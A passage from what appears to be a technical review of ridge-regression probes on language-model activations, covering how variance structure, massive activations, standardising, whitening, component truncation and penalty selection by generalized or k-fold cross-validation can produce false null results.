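In the running example, every direction has the same variance, so alignment can't matter. Suppose instead that 96 of the 4,096 directions have variance 100 and the other 4,000 have variance 1. Keep the population R² at 0.20, and put the signal either entirely in the 96 high-variance directions or entirely in the 4,000 low-variance ones. The error law then gives these scores for the best positive λ:

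| Examples (n) | Signal in high-variance directions | Signal in low-variance directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.00004 |
| 20,000 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

With 1,000 examples, the same activations and estimator give either a clear positive or a perfect null, depending on alignment, even with the best possible penalty.

The probe does much worse on the low-variance signal than the 0.009 it would get if all variances were equal. The 96 high-variance directions contain nothing useful in this case, but ridge shrinks them least, so the probe fits noise along them. A penalty large enough to suppress that noise also erases the low-variance signal.

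A penalty adapted to the covariance matrix could help because, as Nakkiran and colleagues point out, it makes the problem equivalent to one with equal variances. Using it amounts to rescaling every direction to variance 1 before fitting ridge. This requires an estimate of the covariance matrix but no labels, and unlabelled activations are usually easy to collect. With 1,000 labels and a well-estimated covariance matrix, rescaling would raise the low-variance score to 0.009 but lower the high-variance score from 0.14 to 0.009, so it is a poor default when the researcher doesn't know where the signal lies.

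*Beyond weak convergence of signed spectral measures* (2026) proves that ridge can remain optimal when variances are unequal if, in the limit, the signal is distributed over the spectrum in proportion to the number of directions at each variance. Neither version of the two-variance example meets this condition, because each has one group of directions with no signal.

For strong, well-aligned signals, shrinkage can instead be too large even at λ = 0. When d exceeds n, the unpenalised probe already has a positive κ. Patil and colleagues show that the best λ can then be negative, which cancels some of this built-in shrinkage. Most software considers only positive penalties, but this should rarely matter for a weakly encoded property, because more noise calls for more shrinkage.

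Alignment also improves a probe's R² in the model of Li and Sonthalia (2026), for a given population R², even though it can increase the error. *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression* derives the error of an unpenalised probe when one direction has extra variance and all others have equal variance. With 4.1 dimensions per example, as in the running example at n = 1,000, alignment increases this error unless the extra variance is more than about 8.6 times the variance of the other directions. But the paper holds the length of the weight vector fixed, so a better-aligned target also has more variance to explain. The loss as a share of the signal's variance always falls with alignment in the paper's formula, so R² improves.

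### Why the penalty curve can have two dips

*Regularization-wise double descent* (Yilmaz and Heckel, 2022) shows that error can fall, rise and fall again as λ increases. Researchers often picture a single U, with overfitting on one side and excessive shrinkage on the other. When n is much larger than d, the error is approximately a sum of U-shaped curves, one for each feature. The curve for a feature with true weight θ has its minimum at λ = σ²/(nθ²). If the features have very different scales, the minima can be far enough apart for the sum to have two dips.

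One of Yilmaz and Heckel's examples has two features, with standard deviations 1 and 0.15 and weights 1.5 and 10. Both contribute the same variance to the target, 2.25, but their best penalties differ by a factor of 44. Giving each feature its own penalty merges the two dips in the error curve into one and lowers the minimum error. They also observed two dips in neural networks, including a five-layer image classifier trained with 20% of the labels wrong.

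The two-variance example with the low-variance signal also has two dips when n is 5,000:

- At λ near 3.3, held-out R² reaches its maximum of 0.023.
- Between the dips it falls slightly below zero, to about −0.001.
- At λ near 600 it reaches a second, much lower maximum of 0.0003.

At the larger penalty, the probe suppresses the noise in the 96 high-variance directions along with nearly all of the signal. A search that starts from a large λ and stops when the error begins to rise would select that penalty and return a null result, as would a grid that contains only large penalties. A wide grid that compares every value avoids this if the error estimates are accurate enough to detect a difference of 0.02 in R².

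### Why a learning curve can have several peaks

When the variances of the activations fall into well-separated groups, the test error can also have extra peaks as n grows. In a 30-dimensional simulation, Nakkiran and colleagues gave 15 directions a variance of 10 and 15 a variance of 1, with almost all of the signal in the second group. Without a penalty, the error peaked near 15 examples and again at 30. Around 15 examples, the probe has barely enough data to determine its weights along the high-variance directions, and the signal it can't yet fit acts as noise. With a tuned ridge penalty, the average error over 5,000 trials fell steadily. In 2021, Mel and Ganguli developed a general theory of such curves, in which each well-separated scale of variance can add a peak.

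Many low-variance directions can together smooth out the early peak. In the example with 96 high-variance directions, the 4,000 other directions act together like a ridge penalty. At 96 examples, where one might expect a peak, they raise the unpenalised probe's κ to about 88, and overfitting multiplies the error by only 1.4.

Peaks can also arise when different examples vary along different directions. In *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) study datasets in which some examples have exactly zero variance in some directions. They derive a rule for predicting the number and location of the peaks from the pattern of zeros. If all examples share the same principal directions and each has some variance in every direction, only the usual peak at n = d remains.

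This could mislead a researcher. Suppose 3,000 of a model's 4,096 directions vary only on English text and the other 1,096 only on code. A dataset of 3,000 English texts and 5,000 code samples has almost twice as many examples as dimensions, but it has only 3,000 examples for the 3,000 English directions, which is the ratio at which an unpenalised probe performs worst. Real activations are unlikely to separate this cleanly, but pooled datasets could come close.

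Huang and colleagues found extra peaks in two experiments. In one, they added randomly altered copies of each training example, and in the other, they combined real gene-expression data with synthetic samples. Paraphrases in a probing dataset resemble these altered copies, so counting every row may overestimate how much data the dataset contains. Their theory covers penalties close to zero, and they note that a fixed ridge penalty would smooth out the irregularities that cause the peaks.

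The peaks at n > d in *Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent* also don't seem to have the causes that earlier work identified.

### Whether the peak comes from counting parameters wrongly

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) argue in *A U-turn on Double Descent* that such peaks don't contradict the traditional U-shaped relation between a model's complexity and its error, because the usual plots count parameters in a way that mixes two kinds of complexity.

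For linear regression, they prove that the smallest-norm fit with d > n is equivalent to ordinary least squares on n principal components of the training data. Once d passes n, adding features no longer increases the number of fitted weights and only provides a richer set of features from which to build the n components. Error therefore rises as the number of fitted weights grows, then falls as the components improve.

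Curth and colleagues tested this on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. When they varied the number of components and the number of surplus features separately, each gave an ordinary curve without a second descent. They moved the peak away from n = d by switching from adding components to adding surplus features at 2,500, 5,000 or 7,500 components. When they plotted error against a measure of the effective number of parameters, the double descent curve became a more traditional U shape.

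This objection applies directly to comparisons between models of different widths. For a single probe, the model fixes d, and only n varies. When n < d, each new example gives an unpenalised probe one more direction to fit, so its complexity grows as fast as its data. When n > d, the probe still fits only d directions, and more examples make each weight more accurate. The error peaks near n = d, where this change happens. Counting parameters differently explains the peak but doesn't reduce the probe's error there.

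The ratio d/n alone doesn't describe how complex a probe is. At n = 4,500 in the running example, the unpenalised probe fits 4,096 directions and the tuned one in effect fits about 760, although d and n are the same for both. A probing study that reports a null result would be easier to interpret if it gave λ and df₁ as well as n and d.

Curth and colleagues' equivalence also shows that the smallest-norm fit works best if the directions that vary most are also the most useful for prediction. They cite the statistician John Tukey, who thought this likely unless nature is "downright mean".

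## Signals in low-variance directions of real activations

The high-variance directions in a language model's activations may not be the ones that encode the property being probed. Researchers have measured activation variances in many models, but they have far less evidence about which directions encode which properties.

### A few enormous coordinates

Most probes read the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer of a language model adds its output. A few of its coordinates can be thousands of times larger than the rest. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 24 models on the same 5,000 texts. They counted a coordinate as a "massive activation" if its absolute value was above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median for the same token. Twenty of the 24 models had at least one. In Gemma-3-27B-it, the largest value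 was 696,320, against a median of 31.2. The Qwen3.5 models peaked between about 100 and 1,000, so model size doesn't explain the differences between models.

Massive activations typically occur on the first token of a text and barely depend on its content. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them to a single layer, after which they persist. They are also hard to prevent by changing the architecture. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave small models a separate, protected channel for their answers, and the same kind of outlier appeared there.

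If a coordinate has the same huge value in every example, it has no variance, and centring removes it. A huge value matters more when only some examples have it. If a coordinate equals 8,000 in one example out of ten and 0 in the others, while 1,535 other coordinates each have variance 1, that coordinate accounts for 99.97% of the total variance.

The outlier takes up only one direction, so by itself it doesn't hide a signal in the others. But if a researcher sets λ to the average variance, about 3,750 here, every other direction keeps only 0.03% of its weight.

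### How quickly the variances fall

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, counted how many principal components it takes to reach a given share of the variance in activations at individual words in sentences. Each cell gives the number of components for 50% and for 90%.

| Model | d | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 373 / 1,722 | 240 / 2,051 | 35 / 1,119 |
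| OLMo-2-7B | 4,096 | 404 / 1,772 | 310 / 2,279 | 41 / 1,550 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 216 / 1,129 | 8 / 794 | 11 / 611 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 391 / 1,952 | 1 / 1 | 96 / 1,925 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 184 / 835 | 1 / 1 | 9 / 452 |

In the middle of Llama-3.1-8B, the variances fall slowly, with the kth largest roughly proportional to k^−0.85. The lowest-variance half of the directions holds only 10% of the variance, but any of those directions could contain a signal. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) fits power laws to different activations, those inside the feed-forward blocks. When the exponent is above about 1.2, fewer than 10% of the directions hold 80% of the variance.

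Activations in the middle layers of Pythia and Qwen2.5 seem to collapse to a single dimension. Li and Subramani found that this coincides with outlier coordinates, which reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues proved in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) that one token with a very large activation is enough to cause such a collapse. If the first token's activation is 1,000 times as long as each of 999 others, at least 99.9% of the activations' total squared length lies along one direction. The collapse disappeared in Llama-3-8B when they removed the update that creates the very large activation.

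The choice of tokens therefore affects the measured spectrum. Llama-3-8B is nearly one-dimensional in its middle layers when the start token is included, yet the closely related Llama-3.1-8B needs 2,051 components in the table. This may be because Llama adds a start token, where the massive activation occurs, and that token isn't among Li and Subramani's words. Pythia and Qwen2.5 add no start token by default, so their massive activation may occur on the first word of a sentence instead.

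A layer can still hold information despite the collapse. Li and Subramani's ridge probes identified English inflections, such as plural or past tense, with accuracy near 0.9 or above at all depths. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues' linear probes did best between 25% and 75% of the way through the network, where the collapse is strongest.

### Two equal signals under one penalty

Ridge keeps a fraction s/(s + κ) of the weight along a direction with variance s, where κ is the effective penalty. Changing two of the running example's 4,096 directions, so that one has variance 10 and the other 0.01, shows how much this matters. One target depends only on the high-variance direction and another only on the low-variance direction, and each has a population R² of 0.20. With 100,000 examples and λ = 0.98, κ is 1.

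| | Signal at variance 10 | Signal at variance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| True weight | 0.14 | 4.5 |
| Share of the weight kept | 91% | 1% |
| Share of the signal's variance lost | 0.8% | 98% |
| Expected held-out R² | 0.19 | −0.006 |

Both signals are equally predictive, and the probe has 24 examples per dimension, but it recovers almost all of the first signal and none of the second. The second signal's direction varies so little that the probe needs a much larger weight to use it. Ridge penalises the square of the weight, which is 1,000 times as large for the second signal as for the first. With no penalty, the probe would score 0.17 on either target.

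A network can rely heavily on a feature that explains little of the variance in its activations. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a network trained to compute an easy feature and a hard one, with the same kind of final classification for both. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, and the hard one about 5%. If κ equalled the hard feature's variance, ridge would keep half of the hard feature's weight but about 91% of the easy feature's. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) raised the possibility that the most complex signals in brain recordings lie in low-variance components that regressions tend to neglect.

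Some properties of language models do lie in high-variance directions. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) measured the variance along directions that separate true from false statements in 4,096-dimensional activations. At layer 25, the learned direction accounted for 0.5% to 29% of the variance, depending on the task, while an average direction would account for 0.02%. Such results may make signals in high-variance directions look more common than they are, because researchers can measure only the directions that their probes find.

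### When the best penalty is zero or negative

The best ridge penalty λ can be negative when a strong signal lies in high-variance directions, and in real data even a small positive penalty can be too large. Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2018), in *Optimal ridge penalty for real-world high-dimensional data can be zero or negative*, predicted ten blood-chemistry measurements in 64 rats from the activity of 3,116 genes. For five of the ten, the smallest penalty they tried gave the lowest cross-validated error. For four others, the error at tiny penalties was close to the minimum.

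The low-variance directions already act as a penalty. Kobak and colleagues proved that adding many random, low-variance features and taking the smallest-norm exact fit is equivalent, in the limit, to ridge regression. The equivalent alpha is the sum of the added variances, so 4,000 noise directions with variance 0.01 act roughly like an alpha of 40 if there are far fewer examples than noise directions. The fit can use these directions to absorb noise in the labels, so it doesn't need large weights elsewhere. Adding a positive penalty therefore shrinks the signal a second time.

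Wu and Xu (2020) showed in *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* that the best λ is negative when dimensions outnumber examples (d > n), the signal is strong compared with the noise, and the directions with more variance also have larger true weights. With more examples than dimensions, the best λ is never negative.

Searching only positive penalties can reduce R² very little, even when the signal is strong. Kobak and colleagues simulated 64 examples with 1,000 correlated features, where the signal lay along the top principal component and was ten times as strong as the noise. The best alpha was −150. By the error law from the previous section, R² is 0.887 at that alpha and 0.886 at zero. A grid whose smallest alpha is 1,000 would lower R² to about 0.86, which understates the signal but is far from a null result.

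### Centring

Centring subtracts the mean of each coordinate. Suppose one coordinate, with mean 100 and variance 1, contains the whole signal. Least squares without an intercept divides by the mean square, 10,001, instead of the variance, so the fitted weight is about 0.01% of the correct weight. Centring the coordinate first restores the correct weight.

Centring can also produce a null result if the researcher centres the activations but neither centres the target nor fits an intercept. The predictions then average about zero, and R² falls by the target's squared mean divided by its variance. For balanced labels coded 0 and 1, the loss is 1.0. The AUROC doesn't change, which makes this error easy to spot. Subtracting a separate mean for each topic or language is more harmful because it erases any property that is constant within a group.

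### Standardising each coordinate

Standardising divides each centred coordinate by its standard deviation. If the weak direction in the two-signal example is a single coordinate, standardising at the same λ raises its score from −0.006 to 0.14 and lowers the strong direction's score from 0.19 to 0.14. Standardising also stops one massive coordinate from dominating the average variance.

Standardising each coordinate doesn't help when a low-variance direction is a combination of high-variance coordinates. For example, if two coordinates each have a variance of 5.005 and their correlation is 0.998, their sum and difference, scaled to unit length, have variances of 10 and 0.01. Standardising changes these variances to 1.998 and 0.002, but their ratio is still 1,000, so a signal in the difference remains hidden.

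Standardising can also hide a signal that was easy to find. Suppose one coordinate with variance 10 contains a signal with a population R² of 0.20, and 4,000 other coordinates contain only noise with variance 0.01. With 500 examples, a tuned ridge probe should score about 0.196. After standardising, all 4,001 coordinates have variance 1, and the best possible score drops to 0.005. The noise coordinates act as a built-in ridge penalty, and standardising raises its alpha from about 40 to about 4,000. Ullah and Welsh (2024), in *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models*, point out that standardising undoes the small scale of the noise features in Kobak and colleagues' theorem. They also show that adding more and more full-sized noise features shrinks the estimated weights towards zero.

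### Whitening

Whitening, the rescaling from the previous section, gives every principal direction a variance of 1. It can reveal signals in low-variance directions that standardising misses, but it causes problems when the researcher estimates the covariance matrix from too few activations.

If the whitening matrix comes from the training set itself, then XᵀX/n is the identity matrix, and the ridge formula reduces to

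w = Xᵀy / (n(1 + λ)).

After whitening, the penalty divides every weight by the same number. This can correct the scale of the unpenalised probe but can't make any direction less noisy relative to the others. When d exceeds n, the same is true along the directions that the training data span. With 4,500 examples in the running example, even the best λ gives an R² of only about 0.005 after whitening, compared with 0.037 without it. The true variances were already equal, so this loss comes entirely from errors in estimating them.

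Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Whitening and second order optimization both make information in the dataset unusable*, identified a more extreme case. Suppose a researcher whitens 3,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts together in 4,096 dimensions. Whitening makes all 4,000 activations perpendicular to one another, so no test activation resembles any training activation. The probe gives every test text the same prediction, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5 however strong the signal is. Wadia and colleagues expect whitening to have little effect when examples far outnumber dimensions.

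*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, July 2026) measured a related failure in detecting inputs from classes that a model had not seen in training. The detector summarised each input with 77 numbers, most of them describing how the model's representation changed when some of its attention heads were switched off. It then measured the input's Mahalanobis distance (ordinary distance after whitening) from familiar data.

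Whitening divides the squared difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs along each direction by that direction's variance. In the four settings that Balachandran analysed, the 10% of directions with the most variance contained 86–94% of the squared difference, and the 10% with the least contained at most 0.5%. After whitening, the low-variance directions accounted for 9–27% of the measured separation, although they added noise to the distance and almost no information.

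Balachandran then moved the covariance estimate in steps from full whitening to none. In the setting that gained most, AUROC rose from 0.830 to 0.907, but in another it fell from 0.838 to 0.808. Whitening weakened the detector in most settings but didn't reduce it to chance. The detector had no labels, so it couldn't learn that the low-variance directions were useless. A supervised linear classifier scored between 0.87 and 1.00 on the same kind of data, so these results don't show that whitening would hide the signal from a probe.

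### Keeping only the leading components

Some researchers keep the first k principal components and discard the rest before fitting a probe. As Wu and Xu note, this is like putting an infinite penalty on the discarded directions. It helps when the signal lies in the components that remain. In the previous section's example with 96 high-variance directions, suppose the researcher has 4,500 examples, keeps the top 96 components and estimates them accurately. An unpenalised probe then scores 0.18 if the signal is in the high-variance group and −0.02 if it is in the low-variance group. If the probe uses all directions, it scores −7.9 in either case.

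How many components are enough varies between studies:

- *H-Probes* (2026) kept ten components, about 90% of the variance in most layers, to look for tree structures in activations. The probe's correlation improved substantially between 10 and 50 components. The study kept ten for its main experiments because interventions on the model had more specific effects there.
- *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) probed for the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to a hidden state. Scores levelled off at roughly 64 to 128 components, and harder inference problems needed more. Probes on few components did worst in the middle layers.
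- *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) tested single components of the differences between paired activations. On statements about cities, the first component classified truth with 99% accuracy at the answer token. At the full stop, the first scored 51% and the second 97%.

Keeping a fixed share of the variance is risky. In the middle of Qwen2.5-1.5B or Pythia-6.9B, a 90% rule would keep only one component, and that component would mostly reflect the outlier.

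*Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) found that keeping only 64 components barely changed the AUROC of a difference-in-means probe, whose direction is the line between the two class averages. The study then used the same 64 components for its other linear probes. But a difference-in-means probe doesn't divide by the variance, so it gives little weight to small but consistent differences in low-variance directions. A logistic or lightly penalised ridge probe might have used the discarded components, so researchers should repeat the comparison with the probe they will use for the final result.

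### What unlabelled activations can show

A researcher can check several of these choices before using any labels:

- **Outliers:** compare the largest coordinates with the median, and recompute the spectrum without the first token of each text.
- **Shrinkage:** estimate κ for the planned n and λ, then calculate s/(s + κ) for each direction. If a direction keeps 1% of its weight, the probe can't rule out a signal there.
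- **Standardising:** recompute the spectrum afterwards to see whether very weak directions remain.
- **Whitening:** compare the number of activations behind the covariance estimate with d, and keep test activations out of it.
- **Truncation:** report the number of components as well as their share of the variance.

Alignment depends on the property, so researchers can't determine it from unlabelled activations alone, and therefore can't tell from them whether whitening or truncation will help, or whether the best λ is negative. With enough unlabelled data to estimate the covariance well, they can fit ridge probes to both the raw and the whitened activations and choose between them using labelled validation data. A null result from the raw probe alone doesn't rule out a signal in a low-variance direction.

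## How generalized cross-validation chooses the penalty, and when it is accurate

The best λ depends on how strong the signal is and where it lies in the spectrum, so a researcher who doesn't yet know whether there is a signal has to estimate it from the labelled data. Generalized cross-validation (GCV) fits the probe once for each candidate λ and estimates the error on new data by multiplying the training error by a correction factor.

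### From leave-one-out to GCV

GCV approximates leave-one-out cross-validation, in which a researcher fits the probe n times, omits a different example each time and averages the squared errors on the omitted examples. For ridge regression, one fit is enough. The probe's predictions for its own training examples are

ŷ = Sy, where S = X(XᵀX/n + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ/n.

Statisticians call S the hat matrix. Its diagonal entry Sᵢᵢ is how much the prediction for example i rises when that example's label rises by 1.

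Suppose a probe fitted without example i predicts p for it. If the researcher adds the example back with p as its label, the weights don't change, because the probe already fits the new example perfectly. Changing the label from p to its true value yᵢ then moves the prediction by Sᵢᵢ(yᵢ − p). The full-data prediction ŷᵢ is therefore p + Sᵢᵢ(yᵢ − p), which rearranges to

yᵢ − p = (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)/(1 − Sᵢᵢ).

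The left side is the leave-one-out error, and the right side can be computed from the full fit alone. The two sides are exactly equal as long as every fit uses the same alpha.

GCV, which Craven and Wahba introduced in 1978, replaces each Sᵢᵢ with the average, tr S/n:

GCV(λ) = training error / (1 − tr S/n)².

The trace of S estimates df₁, the probe's effective degrees of freedom, from the training activations.

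A case with three examples, one feature, no intercept and alpha = 2 shows both calculations. The squared feature values sum to 6, so Sᵢᵢ is xᵢ²/(6 + 2).

| x | y | Prediction | Residual | Sᵢᵢ | Leave-one-out error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.125 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 1.00 |
| −2 | −3 | −2.25 | −0.75 | 0.5 | −1.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.125 | −0.125 | 0.125 | −0.14 |

Refitting without the first example gives a weight of 1, a prediction of 1 and an error of 1, as in the table. The mean squared error is 0.45 on the training data and 1.09 with leave-one-out. The average Sᵢᵢ is 0.25, so GCV gives 0.45/(1 − 0.25)², or 0.80.

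GCV is lower than leave-one-out here because the second example, which has the largest error, has far more influence on its own prediction than the others do. Such differences in influence shrink when there are many examples and many dimensions. In the running example with 4,500 examples and the best penalty, the average Sᵢᵢ is 0.17, and nearly all values lie between 0.16 and 0.18.

### Why the correction works in high dimensions

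The effective penalty, κ, explains how a formula based on training error can account for noise in the sample covariance, which the leave-one-out argument doesn't explain. According to *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, a ridge probe's training error is approximately (λ/κ)² times its error on new data. By the definition of κ, λ/κ equals 1 − df₁/n, or about 1 − tr S/n. Dividing the training error by (1 − tr S/n)² therefore gives approximately the error on new data.

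In the running example, λ/κ is 0.83 with 4,500 examples and the best penalty. The training error is about 0.66, which alone would imply an R² of 0.34. GCV divides this error by 0.83² to get 0.96, for an R² of 0.04, close to the true expected value of 0.037. An unpenalised probe with 8,192 examples has a training error of 0.40 and fits 4,096 directions, half as many as there are examples. GCV therefore divides 0.40 by 0.5² to get 1.6, for an R² of −0.60, which matches the expected value.

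For any unpenalised probe with more examples than dimensions, the GCV correction is 1/(1 − γ)². This factor closely predicted the held-out error of the birth-year probe in *Pretty Linear Liars*, so GCV would have been accurate on those activations too.

### The limit at λ = 0

When d exceeds n, an unpenalised probe usually fits every label exactly, so its training error is zero. S is then the identity matrix, which makes 1 − tr S/n zero as well, and the GCV formula becomes 0/0.

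The limit still exists. Write K for XXᵀ/n, the n × n matrix of inner products between training activations. For any positive λ, the residuals are λ(K + λI)⁻¹y, and 1 − tr S/n is λ times the average eigenvalue of (K + λI)⁻¹. The factors of λ cancel, which leaves

GCV(0) = (yᵀK⁻²y/n) / (tr K⁻¹/n)².

With 1,000 examples and λ = 0.001, the running example's training error is about 0.00000013 and 1 − tr S/n is about 0.00032. Dividing the training error by the square of 1 − tr S/n gives 1.21, the correct error on new data. Software that computes the tiny numerator and denominator separately may lose accuracy. *Asymptotically free sketched ridge ensembles* (Patil and LeJeune, 2024) suggests evaluating GCV at very small positive and negative λ and interpolating.

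### What the theorems guarantee

Patil, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Consistency of Cross-Validation Estimators for High-Dimensional Ridge Regression*, proved that the gap between GCV and the true error tends to zero as n and d grow in proportion. They made four main assumptions:

- The examples are independent draws from one distribution.
- The target is linear in the features, plus independent noise.
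- The features are linear mixtures of independent variables, and these variables and the noise have slightly more than four finite moments.
- The variances along the principal directions stay between two positive constants, and the weight vector has bounded length.

The theorem holds for unequal variances and any alignment. It also applies to a researcher's particular dataset, whereas many earlier results concerned an average over datasets.

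The convergence is uniform, so the largest gap between GCV and the true error over an interval of λ tends to zero. This matters because the researcher uses the same data to estimate the errors and to pick λ. If GCV is within 0.01 of the true error at every candidate, the selected λ has a true error at most 0.02 above the lowest among the candidates.

The interval can include zero and some negative values, down to −(√γ − 1)² times the smallest variance. In the running example with 1,000 examples, this limit is −1.05. At n = d it is zero, so the guarantee doesn't cover the unpenalised probe where its error peaks. In a simulation with 6,000 examples and 12,000 features, Patil and colleagues found that GCV and leave-one-out both followed the true error closely, whether the signal lay along the highest-variance or the lowest-variance direction.

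They also proved that GCV and leave-one-out agree in the limit, even if the target isn't linear. So in theory it makes little difference that scikit-learn's RidgeCV uses leave-one-out by default.

The theorem assumes a linear target, but the part of a label that a linear probe misses may be a nonlinear function of the activation. *Uniform Consistency of Generalized Cross-Validation for Ridge Regression* (Shinkyu, 2026) extends the theorem to nonlinear targets if the variance of the nonlinear part tends to zero. This extension wouldn't cover the running example if its unexplained 80% were nonlinear. An earlier paper, *Estimating Functionals of the Out-of-Sample Error Distribution in High-Dimensional Ridge Regression* (Patil, Rinaldo and Tibshirani, 2022), is more useful here. It shows that extended versions of GCV and leave-one-out can estimate the whole distribution of errors. As Shinkyu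 notes, this result doesn't assume a particular model for the target, but it does require the target to have more than four finite moments. Labels coded as 0 and 1 always meet this requirement.

Shinkyu also tested GCV on simulated datasets of only 100 examples. The table gives mean squared errors, averaged over 100 runs, for a linear target with a noise variance of 1.

| Features per example | Best λ | λ chosen by GCV | No penalty |
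|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.35 | 1.37 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.40 | 1.41 | 11.67 |
| 1.1 | 1.39 | 1.53 | 11.05 |
| 2 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 2.09 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.19 | 1.19 |

GCV came close to the best λ except at 1.1 features per example. The candidate values of λ included zero, and a single run in which GCV chose a value near zero could account for most of the gap at that ratio. The signal made up 91% of the target's variance, so the simulation provides little evidence about weakly encoded properties.

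None of these theorems gives a rate of convergence. *Quantitative Resolvent Calculus for Sample Covariance Matrices* (Stark and Dörnemann, 2026) proves that, for a linear target, the largest gap between GCV and the true error is of order n^(−1/2), as is the extra error from using the λ that GCV selects. Quadrupling the number of examples therefore roughly halves the bound. The result requires only four finite moments and allows directions with no variance. Like the 2021 theorem, it assumes that the largest variance stays bounded as d grows, which may poorly describe activations with massive coordinates.

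Stark and Dörnemann also found a gap in the 2021 proof. One step adapts a 2011 lemma by Rubio and Mestre, which states that a certain average of n random terms tends to zero even when each term depends on the other examples. Stark and Dörnemann gave a counterexample in which all n terms equal the same random sign, so the average is always +1 or −1. Their proof avoids the lemma but covers only positive λ. The 2021 result for zero and negative λ may well be true, and simulations support it, but the published proof needs a further argument. Shinkyu's proof relies on the same paper.

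All these guarantees assume independent examples. Luo, Li and Sur (2024) proved in *ROTI-GCV* that GCV can be biased when examples are correlated or heavy-tailed. The next section discusses this problem.

### Why k-fold cross-validation can be badly wrong

In k-fold cross-validation, each probe trains on all but one of k equal parts of the data, or 80% of the examples with five folds. The procedure therefore estimates the error of a probe trained on less data than the final one. The resulting bias is small when n is much larger than d, but it can be large when the two are comparable, and it does not vanish as n and d grow in a fixed ratio.

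A fold can also land on the peak at n = d. Suppose the running example had a population R² of 0.90, and a researcher fitted a ridge probe with scikit-learn's default alpha of 1 to 5,120 examples. The error law gives these expected estimates:

| Method | Training examples per fit | Estimated R² |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2,560 | 0.40 |
| 5-fold | 4,096 | −2.3 |
| 10-fold | 4,608 | 0.13 |
| 20-fold | 4,864 | 0.38 |
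| Leave-one-out | 5,119 | 0.50 |

The final probe's expected R² is 0.50, and GCV gives the same value. Five-fold cross-validation gives a false null because it trains on 80% of the 5,120 examples, which is exactly 4,096, the training size at which error peaks. Two folds happen to do better than five or ten here because their training size is well below that peak.

The bias affects the estimated score more than it affects the choice of penalty. In this example, the best alpha is 455 at every sample size, so a researcher who included it in the grid would tend to select it with five folds too, but would estimate an R² of 0.65 for a probe whose true R² is 0.72. When the variances are unequal, the best alpha can change with n, so the bias may also make the choice of penalty worse. The errors are most serious when a researcher reports the cross-validated score of a lightly penalised probe as the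 main result.

### GCV on real data

Patil and LeJeune compared GCV with 2-fold cross-validation on two real datasets with more features than examples. RNA-Seq contained the activity of 20,223 genes in tumours of two types, with 356 training examples. RCV1 contained news stories in two categories, with 20,000 training examples and 30,617 features. The labels were +1 and −1.

They randomly compressed the features to 99 dimensions for RNA-Seq and 515 for RCV1, fitted a ridge regression and averaged five such fits, so these were not ordinary ridge probes. Over ten trials, GCV matched the test error closely on both datasets. Two-fold cross-validation was less accurate at small and negative penalties, especially on RNA-Seq.

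The peak probably explains why RNA-Seq was worse. Two-fold cross-validation fits each model on half the training set, which leaves 178 examples for 99 compressed dimensions and raises the aspect ratio from 0.28 to 0.56. On RCV1, the ratio rises only from 0.03 to 0.05. Using two folds also makes the comparison unusually harsh, because most researchers use five or ten.

In the same experiments, Patil and LeJeune extended GCV to classification error. They replaced each training prediction ŷᵢ with (ŷᵢ − hyᵢ)/(1 − h), where h = tr S/n. This is the leave-one-out prediction with Sᵢᵢ replaced by its average, h, and it removes the influence of the example's own label. The share of corrected predictions with the wrong sign closely matched the classification error on test data.

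Earlier evidence comes from neural networks for images. *More Than a Toy* (Wei, Hu and Steinhardt, 2022) used the gradients of a network's outputs with respect to its parameters as features for ridge regression. It tested networks with 18 to 101 layers, over many sample sizes and penalties. More than 90% of GCV's predictions were within 0.09 of the true error, in both absolute and relative terms. Predictions were slightly less accurate for small penalties.

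Across five combinations of network and dataset, GCV's correlation with the true error was between 0.979 and 0.999. An estimate based on the length of the weight vector correlated negatively with the true error in all five. The features were gradients rather than activations, and the data were images, so the result supports using GCV on learned representations in general more than on language-model probes.

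Wei and colleagues also addressed the worry that theory based on random label noise doesn't apply to labels that the input fully determines. They showed that ridge regression with noisy labels is the limit of a noiseless problem with one extra feature, whose variance tends to zero while its weight grows without bound. Label noise therefore affects ridge regression in the same way as a real signal in a direction with almost no variance. GCV can estimate the error correctly in either case, but researchers can't use it to tell the two cases apart.

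Du, Patil and Kuchibhotla (2023) proved in *Subsample Ridge Ensembles* that GCV can be inconsistent for the average of just two ridge probes trained on random subsets of the examples, although it worked well in their experiments with about ten probes. Patil and LeJeune found a similar failure when they randomly compressed the examples instead of the features.

### A near-best penalty can still give a null result

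The theorems compare the λ that GCV selects with the best λ for the same data. They don't guarantee that the best λ gives a useful probe. In the running example with 1,000 examples, even the best λ gives an expected R² of only 0.009.

GCV's sampling error is also large at this sample size. At a very large λ, the probe predicts zero for every example, so GCV equals the mean squared label. For a Gaussian target with variance 1, the standard error of that mean is √(2/n), or 0.045, which is five times the R² the best probe would achieve.

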